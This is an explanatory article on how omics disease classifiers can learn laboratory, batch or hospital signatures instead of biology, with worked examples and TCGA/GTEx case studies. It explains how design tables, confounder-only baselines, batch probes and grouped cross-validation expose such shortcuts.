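# Omics classifiers that learn batch instead of biology, and how cross-study validation exposes them

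## Omics classifiers and how they come to recognise the laboratory

An omics classifier is a computer model that sorts biological samples into categories, such as cancer and no cancer, using thousands of molecular measurements. The measurements may cover the activity of every gene in a tumour, the chemical marks on its DNA (methylation), the proteins in a blood sample, the bacteria in a stool sample, or the fragments of DNA that dying cells shed into the blood (cell-free DNA). A sample's measurements together make up its omics profile. Researchers build these classifiers to diagnose disease, divide tumours into subtypes and predict how patients will fare.

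Training starts with profiles whose labels, such as case or control, are already known. An algorithm then fits a rule, often just a weighted sum of the measurements, that gives high scores to one label and low scores to the other. Nobody specifies which genes or proteins are related to the disease, so the classifier can pick up patterns that no biologist had predicted. For the same reason, it can use any difference between the cases and controls in the training data, including one that arose because the cases came from one hospital and the controls from another. A classifier that relies on such a difference looks accurate on data from those two hospitals but not on data from a third.

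### Why batches differ

A batch is a group of samples that share a collection site, date, plate, kit or machine. Samples from different batches can give different readings even when the biology is the same. The review *Assessing and mitigating batch effects in large-scale omics studies* attributes this partly to the way analysts use an instrument's reading I as a stand-in for a molecule's concentration C. They assume that the relation I = f(C) stays fixed, but f changes with the experimental conditions. A mass spectrometer's signal drifts over time, so the order in which samples are run affects their readings, and two common ways of isolating messenger RNA capture different sets of molecules. Handling can also alter a sample before any instrument measures it. Proteins in blood change with the time and temperature before a centrifuge separates the plasma, and anticoagulants in the tube and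 repeated freezing and thawing also affect the sample. Groups add further variation when they process their raw data with different programs.

A sample's batch signature is the pattern that reveals its batch, and part of it may be real biology. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied microscope slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive whose codes record which institution supplied each tumour. They attribute a hospital's signature both to how it fixes, stains and scans tissue and to its patients, who differ from those of other hospitals.

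### Confounding and shortcuts

A batch signature does limited damage while every batch holds the same mix of cases and controls. It does more when batch and label are associated, which is called confounding, because a classifier can then use the batch to predict the label. Confounding arises easily, for example when a laboratory collects tissue from patients first and finds healthy controls a year later. Wood and colleagues (2025) found in *Simpler predictive models provide higher accuracy for ovarian cancer detection* that 42 of the 94 cancer samples used to train DELFI-Pro, a blood test for ovarian cancer, came from early processing batches that held no healthy samples.

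Under confounding, the batch signature becomes a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold where the model will be used. The idea comes from machine learning more broadly, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the arrangement changed. Position separated the training pictures as well as shape did, so nothing in them indicated that shape was the intended rule.

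### How researchers score a classifier

Researchers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They divide the samples into several parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been tested. Random-split cross-validation assigns samples to these parts at random, so samples from the same batch end up in both the training and test sets. The classifier is then tested on new samples from laboratories it has already seen in training. A high score within one dataset is weak evidence that a classifier will work on others. *A review of model evaluation metrics for machine learning in genetics* describes a model of patient outcomes in schizophrenia drug trials that had high accuracy within the trial that supplied its training data but did no better than chance in other trials.

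Two measures of performance recur in this field. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random case scores higher than a random control; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the samples are ranked. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged over the classes, and it also depends on the threshold above which a sample counts as a case. In a group of 90 healthy people and 10 patients, a model that labels everyone healthy has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports balanced accuracy for a model trained to recognise which of three collections a breast scan came from, because the unequal sizes of the collections could have produced a good plain accuracy by themselves.

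### A worked model with two features

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how a good cross-validation score and a useless classifier go together. Let the label y be +1 for a case and −1 for a control, with both equally common. Let the batch b also be +1 or −1, and let it equal y in 90% of samples, so that one laboratory handled mostly cases and the other mostly controls. Each profile has two features:

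- feature 1 = 0.5y + noise (the biology)
- feature 2 = 2b + noise (the batch)

The noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Feature 2 contains no biology at all.

A linear discriminant computes a weighted sum of the features. Because the features here are uncorrelated within each label and the two labels mirror each other, a feature's weight is its mean among cases divided by its variance among cases. For feature 1, that is 0.5 / 1 = 0.50. For feature 2, the mean among cases is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6. Noise contributes 1 to its variance, and having a tenth of the cases in the other batch adds 4 − 1.6² = 1.44, for a total of 2.44. The weight is therefore 1.6 / 2.44, or about 0.66. The batch feature gets the larger weight despite its larger variance because its means for cases and controls are much further apart.

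The classifier labels a sample as a case if its weighted sum, the score, is above zero. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of √(0.50² + 0.66²), about 0.82. A case from batch +1 has an average score of 0.25 + 1.31 = 1.56, which is 1.9 standard deviations above zero, so under a normal distribution 97% of such cases are classified correctly. A case from batch −1 averages 0.25 − 1.31 = −1.06, and only 10% of those are classified correctly. Controls follow the same pattern in reverse. Random-split cross-validation keeps the 90:10 mixture in every test part, so the accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 10%, or 88%. Feature 2 alone would reach 88.2%, against 88.4% for the two together, so the biology adds almost nothing.

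Suppose the classifier is used in a new laboratory whose measurements all resemble batch +1, so that every sample has b = +1. It still classifies 97% of cases correctly, but only 10% of controls, so it labels nine healthy people in ten as ill. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is about 53%. A classifier that used feature 1 alone would get 69% in both the original data and the new laboratory, because the mean of that feature lies half a standard deviation on the correct side of zero wherever the sample comes from. A team choosing between the two by random-split cross-validation would pick the first classifier, which scores nineteen points higher on that test but does worse in the new laboratory.

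The failure looks milder when measured by AUC, which falls from 0.93 in cross-validation to 0.67 in the new laboratory, where feature 1 alone would have 0.76. Since every sample there has the same b, the batch term raises all scores by 1.31 and leaves their ranking partly intact. Raising the threshold by the same amount would bring balanced accuracy back up to 62%. The remaining seven points cannot be recovered, because the score still carries noise from a feature that is no longer related to the label. A uniform shift can do harm even when the classifier never learned a batch. *Assessing and mitigating batch effects in large-scale omics studies* describes a clinical trial in which a new RNA-extraction solution shifted a gene-based risk score and misclassified 162 patients, 28 of whom received incorrect or unnecessary chemotherapy.

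Both simple weighted sums and large neural networks can learn to recognise the study instead of the biology. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) compared the two kinds of model on skull measurements pooled from several studies. A classifier given only the name of each specimen's study was nearly perfect on the parts of the data where study and label went together, and at or near chance on the part where labels varied within a study. A deep network and a standard statistical method using 94 points on the skull both showed the same split. The cause was therefore how the studies had been pooled, rather than the type of model.

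### Why more of the same data does not help

The figures in the worked model already assume unlimited training data. The weights 0.50 and 0.66 are the values on which the discriminant settles as the number of samples grows, so another ten thousand samples from the same two laboratories, with the same 90% match between batch and label, would only fix them more exactly. The match itself is what counts. Repeating the calculation for other values gives:

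| Samples whose batch matches the label | Weight of feature 2 (feature 1 has 0.50) | Accuracy, random split | Balanced accuracy, new laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| 70% | 0.18 | 74% | 64% |
| 90% | 0.66 | 88% | 53% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 98% | 51% |

The two accuracies move in opposite directions: the worse the design, the better the classifier looks at home.

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, ran an experiment of this form on tissue images. They trained linear classifiers to tell tumour from normal tissue in lymph nodes from two Dutch hospitals. Every training set held 30,000 image patches, half of them tumour, and only the hospitals' shares changed, from an even split to one in which all the tumour came from one hospital and all the normal tissue from the other. Accuracy fell from above 90% to below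 chance. It could fall so far because the test set reversed the association, with tumour only from the hospital that had supplied normal tissue. (Reversing it in the worked model gives 10%.)

The image features in that experiment came from nine foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on up to 1.5 million unlabelled slides. The newer models, which had more training data, generally carried stronger hospital signatures, although they held up somewhat better than older ones when the confounding was only partial. A later comparison, *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026), again found AUCs near zero for existing pathology models under complete confounding, while its own image representation stayed close to perfect on one dataset. Changing the features can thus help even when adding samples does not. Geirhos and colleagues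 argue more generally that shortcuts persist when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because large and varied datasets still contain systematic biases.

### How weak differences add up

A batch signature can be spread across many genes. A single gene that separated two laboratories as sharply as feature 2 may look contrived, and a careful analyst would probably spot it. Suppose instead that each of 400 genes reads 0.1 above its overall mean in one batch and 0.1 below it in the other, again with noise of standard deviation 1. One such gene identifies the batch 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With 50 samples in each batch, the gap between the two averages is about the size of its own standard error, so testing the genes one by one would miss most of them.

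When the 400 readings are added together, the shifts sum to 40, but the independent noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only to √400 = 20. Dividing the total by 20 gives 2b plus noise of standard deviation 1, which is feature 2, and it identifies the batch 98% of the time. The strength of the signature grows with the square root of the number of affected genes. Real genes rise and fall together somewhat, so less of their noise cancels and the growth is usually slower. The classifier can find this sum without any record of the batches, because where batch and label are confounded, training on the label favours the same weights. Weak traces of disease add up in the same way, which is much of the reason for measuring thousands of molecules.

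### Shortcut learning and data leakage

Two bodies of work outside biology describe this failure using the same example, a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the model had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, classify the case as data leakage, a spurious relationship between the inputs and the label that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Their survey found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Several of their eight types fit an omics classifier that recognises the laboratory, because a feature may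 be an illegitimate proxy for the label, test samples may depend on training samples, or the test set may come from a different place than the one the claim is about. They add that dependence between training and test samples does no harm if the claim concerns data with the same dependence. By that standard, the worked model's 88% is a fair forecast for the next samples from the same two laboratories, provided that nine in ten still match, but not for samples from any other hospital.

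## Checking the study design before training

How closely batch matched label determined how well the model in the worked example performed in a new laboratory. An analyst can measure this match from the sample records alone, before training a classifier, and some datasets fail this check.

### The design table

The first check is a table that counts the cases and controls in every batch. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* lists dates, instrument, operator and specimen collection among the details a study should record. The hospital, plate and reagent kit should be recorded too. Each of these variables needs its own table, since a study can spread cases and controls evenly across machines but still collect all the controls a year after the cases. Methylation arrays also need tables for the chip and the position on it. One common chip holds 12 samples in six rows and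 two columns, and its readings can drift from the first row to the last.

For the training data of DELFI-Pro, the ovarian cancer test from the previous section, the table has two lines:

| Processing batches | Cancer | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 42 | 0 |
| 17–38 | 52 | 182 |

The zero is the warning sign, because the classifier had no data from which to learn that the oddities of the early batches were unrelated to cancer. Wood's team found the problem through the sample names. In the public data files, 85 names began with "PGDX" and the other 394 with "CGPL", and the original paper's supplementary data placed every PGDX sample in the early batches. Among the cancer samples alone, 17 of the 39 measures of chromosome copy number distinguished the two prefixes with an AUC above 0.75.

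Measurement dates can produce the same pattern. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes how Akey and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of gene expression between two ethnic groups. The laboratory had measured most of the European participants two years before the Asian ones. This gap probably accounted for more than 4,000 genes that the original study had reported as different. Sometimes every batch holds a single class, a layout that *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* calls "extreme yet not uncommon".

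*Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis* (Buhule, Minster and colleagues, 2014) shows how chip layout alone can create apparent differences between groups. The team compared DNA methylation in 46 obese and 46 lean Samoan men, with the two groups on separate chips, and found differences at 25,650 of about 470,000 sites. They then applied ComBat, a widely used program that shifts and rescales each batch to match the others, and the count rose to 94,191. Repeat measurements of the same samples agreed better after the correction, so it appeared to have worked, and the team submitted the results to a conference. But they were uneasy about the layout, so they repeated the study with 92 other men from the same population, this time balancing obese and lean men across chips and rows. They found no differences, with or without ComBat. The second group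 was slightly younger, but that seems far too small a change to explain the loss of all 94,191 findings.

The table is still needed when samples are assigned to batches at random. With many small batches, a single random assignment can leave batch and label strongly correlated, as *Omixer* points out, so the analyst should check the assignment before laboratory work starts.

When a table has dozens of rows, a summary statistic helps. In *MLHeatmap*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) classified 511 colorectal tumours from TCGA into four molecular subtypes and tested whether subtype was associated with tissue source site, TCGA's institution code. A chi-square test on the 15 larger sites found an association that was very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 1.7 × 10⁻⁸) but modest in strength, with a Cramér's V of 0.285 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). V is the better guide to how much a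 classifier might gain from the association, because the P value mostly indicates that one exists.

Batch variables also need to be cross-tabulated against each other. Wang, Mennea and colleagues (2025), in *A standardized framework for robust fragmentomic feature extraction*, gathered cell-free DNA data on 430 healthy people from seven studies. The samples clustered by study, by extraction kit and by the kit used to prepare the DNA for sequencing. Each study had used its own kits, so no analysis of those seven studies can determine which of the three caused the clustering.

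### What batch alone can predict

A confounder-only baseline turns the table into a score. It is a model that predicts the label from batch, site, date or age, without any molecular data. Take 200 samples in two batches:

| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 80 | 20 |
| Batch B | 20 | 80 |

The best rule labels every sample in batch A a case and every sample in batch B a control. This classifies 160 of the 200 samples correctly, an accuracy of 0.80. The AUC is the probability that the rule ranks a random case above a random control, with ties counted as half. The case comes from A and the control from B with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the rule then ranks them correctly. They come from the same batch, and so tie, with probability 0.32. The AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The phi coefficient, the two-by-two version of Cramér's V, is (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / (100 × 100) = 0.6.

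Batch alone predicts case status in these samples with an accuracy of 0.80, so a molecular model has to be compared with 0.80 rather than with the 0.50 expected from random guessing. A model that scores below this baseline may still contain real biology. In the worked model, feature 1 did, although its accuracy was 69% and batch alone gave 90%. Computing the AUC separately within each batch helps to distinguish biological signal from batch effects, because a rule based on batch alone has an AUC of 0.50 there. Accuracy within a batch would be misleading, since calling everyone in batch A a case is right 80% of the time.

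For DELFI-Pro, the rule "early batch means cancer" gives an accuracy of 81% and an AUC of 0.72 on the training samples. The published model's cross-validated AUC was 0.96, so batch alone does not explain its performance. Two blood proteins by themselves also reached 0.96. In other cell-free DNA data, discussed later, institution alone predicts cancer with an AUC of 0.87. When a study has many small sites, a baseline that uses only the site needs cross-validation like any other model, because otherwise a site with one sample always predicts that sample's label correctly.

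### How much of the variation goes with batch

The table shows whether recognising the batch could help a classifier predict diagnosis, but not whether the profiles differ by batch. A common first check for such differences is to estimate how much of the variation in the profiles is associated with batch and how much with diagnosis.

PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance) uses distances between profiles to measure how much of their variation is associated with batch. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of samples, divided by the number of samples. Applying the same formula within each batch and adding the results gives the variation within batches. R² is the share of the total that remains after subtracting the variation within batches, so an R² of 0.10 means that differences between batches make up a tenth of the variation among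 profiles. Shuffling the batch labels many times shows how large an R² would arise by chance. With k batches and N samples, the chance R² averages (k − 1)/(N − 1), which is about 5% for 28 sites and 511 tumours but only 0.6% for four subtypes. Comparing raw R² values therefore favours the variable with more categories.

Researchers often report R² for batch beside R² for diagnosis, as in the Alzheimer's microbiome data discussed later. When batch and diagnosis are confounded, these values overlap. Suppose that in the 200-sample example, batch explains 10% of the variation and disease has no effect. Diagnosis, tested alone, will still appear to explain 0.6² × 10% = 3.6%, because its correlation with batch is 0.6. Testing diagnosis after accounting for batch removes this false 3.6%, but it also removes any real disease effect that coincides with batch. A large R² for site may also partly reflect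 differences between the sites' patients, as *PCA-Plus* notes for TCGA.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the profiles vary most, then the next, and so on. Analysts usually plot the first two components and colour the samples by batch. Hui, Kong and Goh (2024), in *Thinking points for effective batch correction on biomedical data*, warn that the batch effect may be in the third component or a later one, which this plot leaves out, and recommend testing each component for association with batch. Lee and colleagues tested the first two components in their colorectal tumour data and found that site explained more of the first component than subtype did, while subtype explained more of the second.

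Single-number summaries can also miss batch effects or indicate ones that aren't there. *Detecting and Quantifying Variability in Mass Spectrometry-Based Metabolomics Datasets* describes guided PCA, which finds the direction that best separates the batches and divides the variance along it by the variance along the ordinary first principal component. Hui and colleagues show that this ratio can miss batches that have the same average but visibly different spreads. In a simulated unbalanced design, it indicated a strong batch effect even though they had added none.

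A dataset can have a batch effect even if its PCA plot shows no clusters, as the 400 weakly shifted genes from the previous section show. If those genes, each shifted by 0.1 against noise of standard deviation 1, are among 20,000 genes, batch accounts for 4 parts in 20,004 of the total variance, an R² of 0.0002. Yet the sum of the 400 still identifies the batch almost perfectly, because the variance along that direction is 5, with 1 from noise and 4 from batch. If two ordinary biological processes each move 400 other genes up and down together by a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance along each of their directions is 1 + 400 × 0.04 = 17, so they take the first two components and batch falls to the third. PCA ranks directions only by variance, but a classifier is trained to use directions that separate the classes, however little variance they carry.

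An early analysis of TCGA brain tumours, *Why Is There a Lack of Consensus on Molecular Subgroups of Glioblastoma?*, found no gross clustering by clinical centre or batch in such plots and rightly urged caution in reading them. A batch probe, which is a classifier trained to predict the batch, is a more sensitive test.

### Tumours from one project, normal tissue from another

Analysts sometimes create the confounding themselves. TCGA holds thousands of tumours but few normal samples, most of them taken from tissue next to a tumour. Analysts commonly pool it with the Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx), which holds thousands of normal samples and no tumours. In the pooled data, the project a sample came from almost determines whether it is labelled tumour or normal.

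*Cancer-testis antigen CEP55 serves as a prognostic biomarker* compared 9,807 TCGA tumours with 7,873 normal samples, of which 727 came from TCGA and 7,146 from GTEx. A rule that labels every TCGA sample a tumour and every GTEx sample normal would be right for 96% of them. For some cancers, project and tumour status match completely. *Contribution of m5C RNA Modification-Related Genes to Prognosis and Immunotherapy Prediction* compared 379 ovarian tumours from TCGA with 88 normal samples from GTEx, so the same rule would be right for 100% of them.

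Classifiers trained on pooled data of this kind do extremely well. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression Profiling*, trained four kinds of model to tell tumour from healthy tissue in 17,600 samples from TCGA, GTEx and a childhood cancer project. On a random split, all four had a balanced accuracy above 99%. For breast tissue, the 100 genes that a model had ranked least important were enough to reach the best score, and about 90% of all genes differed between the classes. A project-wide shift would produce this pattern, but so might cancer, which changes the expression of many genes. The same models scored 98.5% or more on breast samples from TCGA alone, where differences between projects could not help them. Telling tumour from normal tissue is an easy task, and the pooled score cannot show which signal the models used.

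There are serious arguments for the practice. A tumour may alter the tissue around it. *Identification of stromal cell proportion-related genes in the breast cancer tumor microenvironment* gives this as its reason for preferring GTEx samples as controls. Some of the difference between the projects comes from software, and reprocessing the raw data with one program removes that part. The CEP55 study relied on this reprocessing, done through a public resource called Toil, for its batch correction.

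In *Unifying cancer and normal RNA sequencing data from different sources*, Wang, Armenia and colleagues (2018) compared bladder, prostate and thyroid samples from TCGA and GTEx. With the projects' published expression values, samples grouped by project. After uniform reprocessing, they grouped mainly by tissue, but the second principal component still separated TCGA from GTEx. Samples of the same tissue came together only after reprocessing followed by ComBat, and ComBat without reprocessing was not enough. The team left out ovarian cancer, sarcoma and melanoma because TCGA had too few or no normal samples of those tissues.

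A little algebra shows why those samples matter. For one gene, let m be the average in normal tissue as TCGA measures it, d the change in tumours and p the shift between projects:

- TCGA tumours: m + d
- TCGA normals: m
- GTEx normals: m + p

Without the middle group, the TCGA normals, the data give only the difference d − p, and any split between disease and project fits equally well. Regression software typically rejects such a design with a "not full rank" error. With the middle group, d is the TCGA tumours minus the TCGA normals, and p is the GTEx normals minus the TCGA normals. *A disease-contextualized atlas of proteome-scale molecular influences of natural products* (2026) fits a model of this form, with one term for study and one for disease.

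The solution weakens the defence because, in that model, the estimate of d rests on the TCGA normals, while the GTEx samples only help to estimate how much a gene varies. If a nearby tumour has altered the TCGA normals by an amount a, the estimated project shift becomes p − a. Subtracting it moves the GTEx samples to m + a, which gives them the alteration they were meant to avoid.

### When no analysis can rescue the data

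If one batch holds all the cases and another all the controls, you cannot tell from the profiles how much of the difference is due to disease. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*, point out that subtracting each batch's average would then remove the real difference along with the artefact. Leaving the data uncorrected keeps both. *Integrated multi-omics analysis and machine learning identify G protein-coupled receptor-related signatures* comes close to this case. It combined TCGA sarcomas with GTEx muscle and fat and applied ComBat, which had almost no information for estimating the technical shift between the two projects. Results on its separate validation set of 44 tumours and 18 normal samples are better evidence than any score on the pooled data.

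When confounding is partial and some batches contain both classes, the analyst can drop the rest. Wood's team retrained DELFI-Pro without the 42 early cancers, and its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.94 in cross-validation but rose from 0.93 to 0.95 on the external samples. Both changes are small, but they are in the directions one would expect after removing a shortcut. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) compared tumour and normal tissue within individual TCGA sites, using the 30 that had at least eight samples of each. Expression of one gene, PLAC9P1, was lower in tumours by more than half a standard deviation at 22 of the 30 sites and higher by that much at none, so an uneven mix of sites cannot explain its effect.

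Bridging samples can repair a design that has no overlap. The laboratory runs the same material in every batch and expresses each measurement as a ratio to it, which cancels a shift common to the whole batch. Yu and colleagues tested this on cell lines from a family of four, using one daughter's as the reference and running each other member's in five batches not shared with the other two. Ratios worked well for predicting the donors' age and sex across batches, as did SVA, a method that infers hidden batch effects without reference samples. ComBat and mean-centring did no better than leaving the data uncorrected. However, because each person's material was spread over five batches, the data contained some information about how much batches differ, which a design with one batch per class lacks. A reference added in the laboratory also cannot correct for blood that one hospital left standing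 too long before processing. If stored samples remain, rerunning cases and controls side by side removes the differences between runs, but not those from collection.

Otherwise, the study has to make a narrower claim. *A Pan-Cancer Analysis of microRNA Tissue Specificity and Its Association with Dysregulation* analysed TCGA and GTEx separately and treated agreement between them as supportive replication, not full independent validation. The ovarian data above cannot support a test for cancer, but they can support comparisons among the 379 tumours, such as between patients who survive for longer and shorter periods, if a table of outcome against hospital passes the same check.

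## Predicting the contributing hospital from TCGA profiles

Sample records can show that hospital and diagnosis are correlated, but not whether the hospital can be predicted from the profiles. TCGA is well suited to testing this because its codes record the source of every tumour. It holds gene-expression profiles of more than 10,000 tumours of 33 cancer types. According to the Cancer Imaging Archive, which stores scans of some of the same patients, TCGA collected tissue from many sites worldwide to reach its targets, usually about 500 specimens per cancer type.

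### What a TCGA barcode records

The Genomic Data Commons (GDC) distributes the molecular data, and GDC's *TCGA Barcode* explains the identifiers. The barcode TCGA-02-0001-01C-01D-0182-01 breaks down as follows:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 02 | Tissue source site: glioblastomas (brain tumours) from the MD Anderson cancer centre |
| 0001 | Patient |
| 01C | Solid tumour, third vial |
| 01D | First portion of the tissue, DNA extract |
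| 0182 | The 182nd plate, each with 96 wells |
| 01 | Centre that received the plate: the Broad Institute |

Each contributing hospital sent its tissue to a central laboratory, which divided it, extracted DNA and RNA, loaded the extracts onto plates and shipped the plates to the centres that took the measurements. Any of these steps could introduce technical differences.

TCGA issued its site codes per institution and study, so code 02 covers only one of MD Anderson's studies, and an institution that contributed two kinds of cancer has at least two codes. *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (Chowdhury and Kamal, 2026) reports 672 codes among 8,374 tumours, with each code covering a single cancer type. GDC lists more than 400 processing batches from the central laboratories, and each of these also belongs to one cancer, apart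 from one batch of controls. Colon cancer has 22 batches, rectal cancer 11 and acute myeloid leukaemia one. A TCGA tumour's site code or processing batch is therefore enough to identify its cancer type.

### Building a batch probe

An analyst builds a batch probe the same way as a disease classifier, but uses the site or plate as the label. The test set must contain the same sites as the training set, because a classifier can only predict labels it was trained on. Howard and colleagues, whose study of tissue slides raised the concern about site signatures in TCGA, spread each site's patients evenly over three folds. They ran a separate probe for each of six cancers, with average AUCs of 0.964 to 0.998.

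The meaning of a successful prediction depends on whether the target is the site code or the plate number. The site code reflects everything specific to a hospital's collection, from its patients to how it freezes tissue. The plate number mostly reflects what happened after the tissue left the hospital. If a probe can distinguish plates among tumours from one hospital, the likely causes are laboratory processing and changes over time, because the patients all came from the same place.

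TCGA's sites differ in size, so balanced accuracy is a better score for a probe than plain accuracy. Among the 13 site codes for rectal cancer, always predicting the largest gives a balanced accuracy of only 1/13, or about 8%. A common alternative is the AUC for each site against all the others, averaged over sites. Very small sites have too few tumours for either measure, so analysts often set a minimum number of tumours per site. In the colorectal data of Lee and colleagues, 15 of the 28 codes had ten or more tumours, and those 15 covered 465 of the 511 tumours.

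Small sites can also produce high scores by chance. If n₁ tumours come from one site and n₂ from the others, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)). For a site with 10 of those 465 tumours, that is 0.09, so a useless probe would exceed 0.65 for about one such site in twenty. To estimate how high chance scores can be in the data at hand, the analyst builds a permutation null by shuffling the site labels among the tumours, training and testing the probe again from the beginning, and repeating this many times. If 4 of 999 shuffled runs match or beat the real score, the P value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.005. Shuffling the labels only among tumours of the same molecular subtype tests whether the profile predicts the site better than the subtype alone does.

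The probe should also be at least as good at detecting weak patterns as the disease classifier it checks. Kömen and colleagues standardised the stain colours of TCGA lung slides, a common remedy for differences between hospitals. A linear probe still identified the source site more than 80% of the time for most of the image models they tested. They infer that the colour correction removes the more obvious part of the site signature and leaves subtler features that the probe can use.

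### Why the probe has to stay within one cancer type

Across cancer types, a probe can score well at predicting the hospital by recognising only the cancer. A model that identifies all 33 cancers perfectly but cannot tell hospitals apart could name the same hospital code for every tumour of a given cancer. It would be right about every tumour from 33 of the 672 codes and wrong about the rest, giving a balanced accuracy of 4.9%, or 33 times the 0.15% expected from random guessing. Its AUC would be nearly perfect, because a typical cancer makes up about 3% of the tumours, and the model ranks tumours of the right cancer above the other 97% while leaving those within the cancer tied. The AUC for a typical site is therefore 0.97 + 0.03/2, or 0.985, which is in the range that Howard's team reached by recognising hospitals. Shuffling the labels across the whole archive would not expose the problem,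 because it also removes the link between hospital and cancer type.

Estimates of how much variation is associated with site have the same problem. The shares for batch and diagnosis overlap whenever the two are confounded. Here, each site contributes only one cancer type, so site accounts for all the variation that cancer type does, even if hospitals have no effect, and the two shares can add up to more than 100%. *HistoAtlas* (2026), an atlas of features measured on tumour slides, rescales the shares to allow for such totals. It also measures the variation between sites within each cancer type, which removes the overlap.

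Even within a single cancer, a probe can use biology to predict the hospital, because hospitals treat different patients. In TCGA breast cancer, Howard's team found that hormone receptor status, molecular subtype and *TP53* mutations all varied by site. They therefore trained a second probe on clinical characteristics alone. Its average AUC across the six cancers was 0.623, with a range of 0.511 to 0.781, far below the scores from slides. This gap means that recorded patient differences cannot explain most of the signature, although unrecorded ones might explain some of it.

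### Site and plate in the molecular data

Howard, Kather and Pearson raised the question about models that use TCGA's genomic data in a two-page letter, *Multimodal deep learning* (2023). They were responding to Chen and colleagues, who had combined slides with genomic data to predict patient outcomes in 14 types of cancer. The combination did better than either slides or genomic data alone in 12 of the 14. It also outperformed standard survival models based on age, sex and tumour grade. In the letter's title, Howard and colleagues asked whether this was "an improvement in prognostication or a reflection of batch effect".

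A batch effect could produce results like these. Howard's earlier study found that the share of patients whose disease progressed within three years differed between sites in most of the cancers it covered, so identifying the hospital would help a model predict the outcome. If slides and genomic data each identify the hospital imperfectly, the two together identify it better than either alone, and the combined model would predict the outcome better. Outperforming age, sex and grade does not rule this out, because clinical characteristics identify the hospital only weakly.

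But combining two sources of real biology would also work better than using one. *Application of digital pathology‐based advanced analytics of tumour microenvironment organisation* reports that, in high-risk pancreatic cancers, the combined model gave weight to the supporting tissue around the tumour, which suggests a biological basis. This evidence is limited because a hospital's staining affects that tissue too. A more direct test would be to train all three models on one set of hospitals and test them on another. The combined model's advantage should shrink if it came from recognising hospitals.

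Dawood, Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-linking breast tumor transcriptomic states and tissue histology*, summarised the expression of 5,676 genes in 1,082 TCGA breast cancers as 200 groups of genes that vary together, with each group either on or off in a given patient. A site signature that changes the expression of many genes at once could easily have become one of these groups. As a quality check, they therefore trained two models, one linear and one based on decision trees, to predict the tissue source site from the 200 values. In five-fold cross-validation, the groups were not highly predictive of the site.

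The groups should predict the hospital to some extent even without any technical artefact, because one of the 200 closely follows oestrogen receptor status, which differs between TCGA's sites. The test also covers only the 200 on-off values, not the thousands of readings they summarise. Summarising the readings this way discards most small shifts, so the full expression profiles may predict the site much better than the groups do. The same patterns of expression appeared in two other breast cancer collections, which is further evidence that the groups are biological.

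Other studies have looked for variation by site or plate without training a probe. Chowdhury and Kamal cite earlier work that identified the sequencing plate as a major source of unwanted variation in TCGA's expression data, along with the number of sequenced fragments per sample and the share of tumour cells in the tissue. But *Identification of Prognostic Markers in Cholangiocarcinoma Using Altered DNA Methylation* checked TCGA's bile-duct cancers with MBatch, a program for detecting batch effects, and found none in methylation, gene expression or microRNA data. GDC lists only two processing batches for that cancer, so there were few batch differences to find.

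### Classifying 33 cancers from unfamiliar sites

Chowdhury and Kamal measured how much a classifier gains when its training data include samples from the site it is tested on. They took one tumour from each of 10,469 patients, covering all 33 cancer types in TCGA, and set aside 2,095 as a test set. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the other 8,374 to predict cancer type from the expression of 1,000 genes, using a weighted sum of the readings for each type. To choose the genes, they discarded those whose expression followed sample quality, kept 3,000 whose expression differed between cancer types, and selected the 1,000 most useful to a large set of decision trees.

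They then scored this procedure with two kinds of five-fold cross-validation. One assigned tumours to folds at random within each cancer type. The other, a form of grouped cross-validation, kept all tumours with the same site code in the same fold, so the classifier was never trained on tumours from a test site. They selected the genes afresh on each training set, because genes chosen using data from the test sites could have carried those sites' signatures into the model. Before seeing the results, the pair decided to call a loss of up to 0.01 in balanced accuracy small, 0.01 to 0.03 moderate and anything larger substantial.

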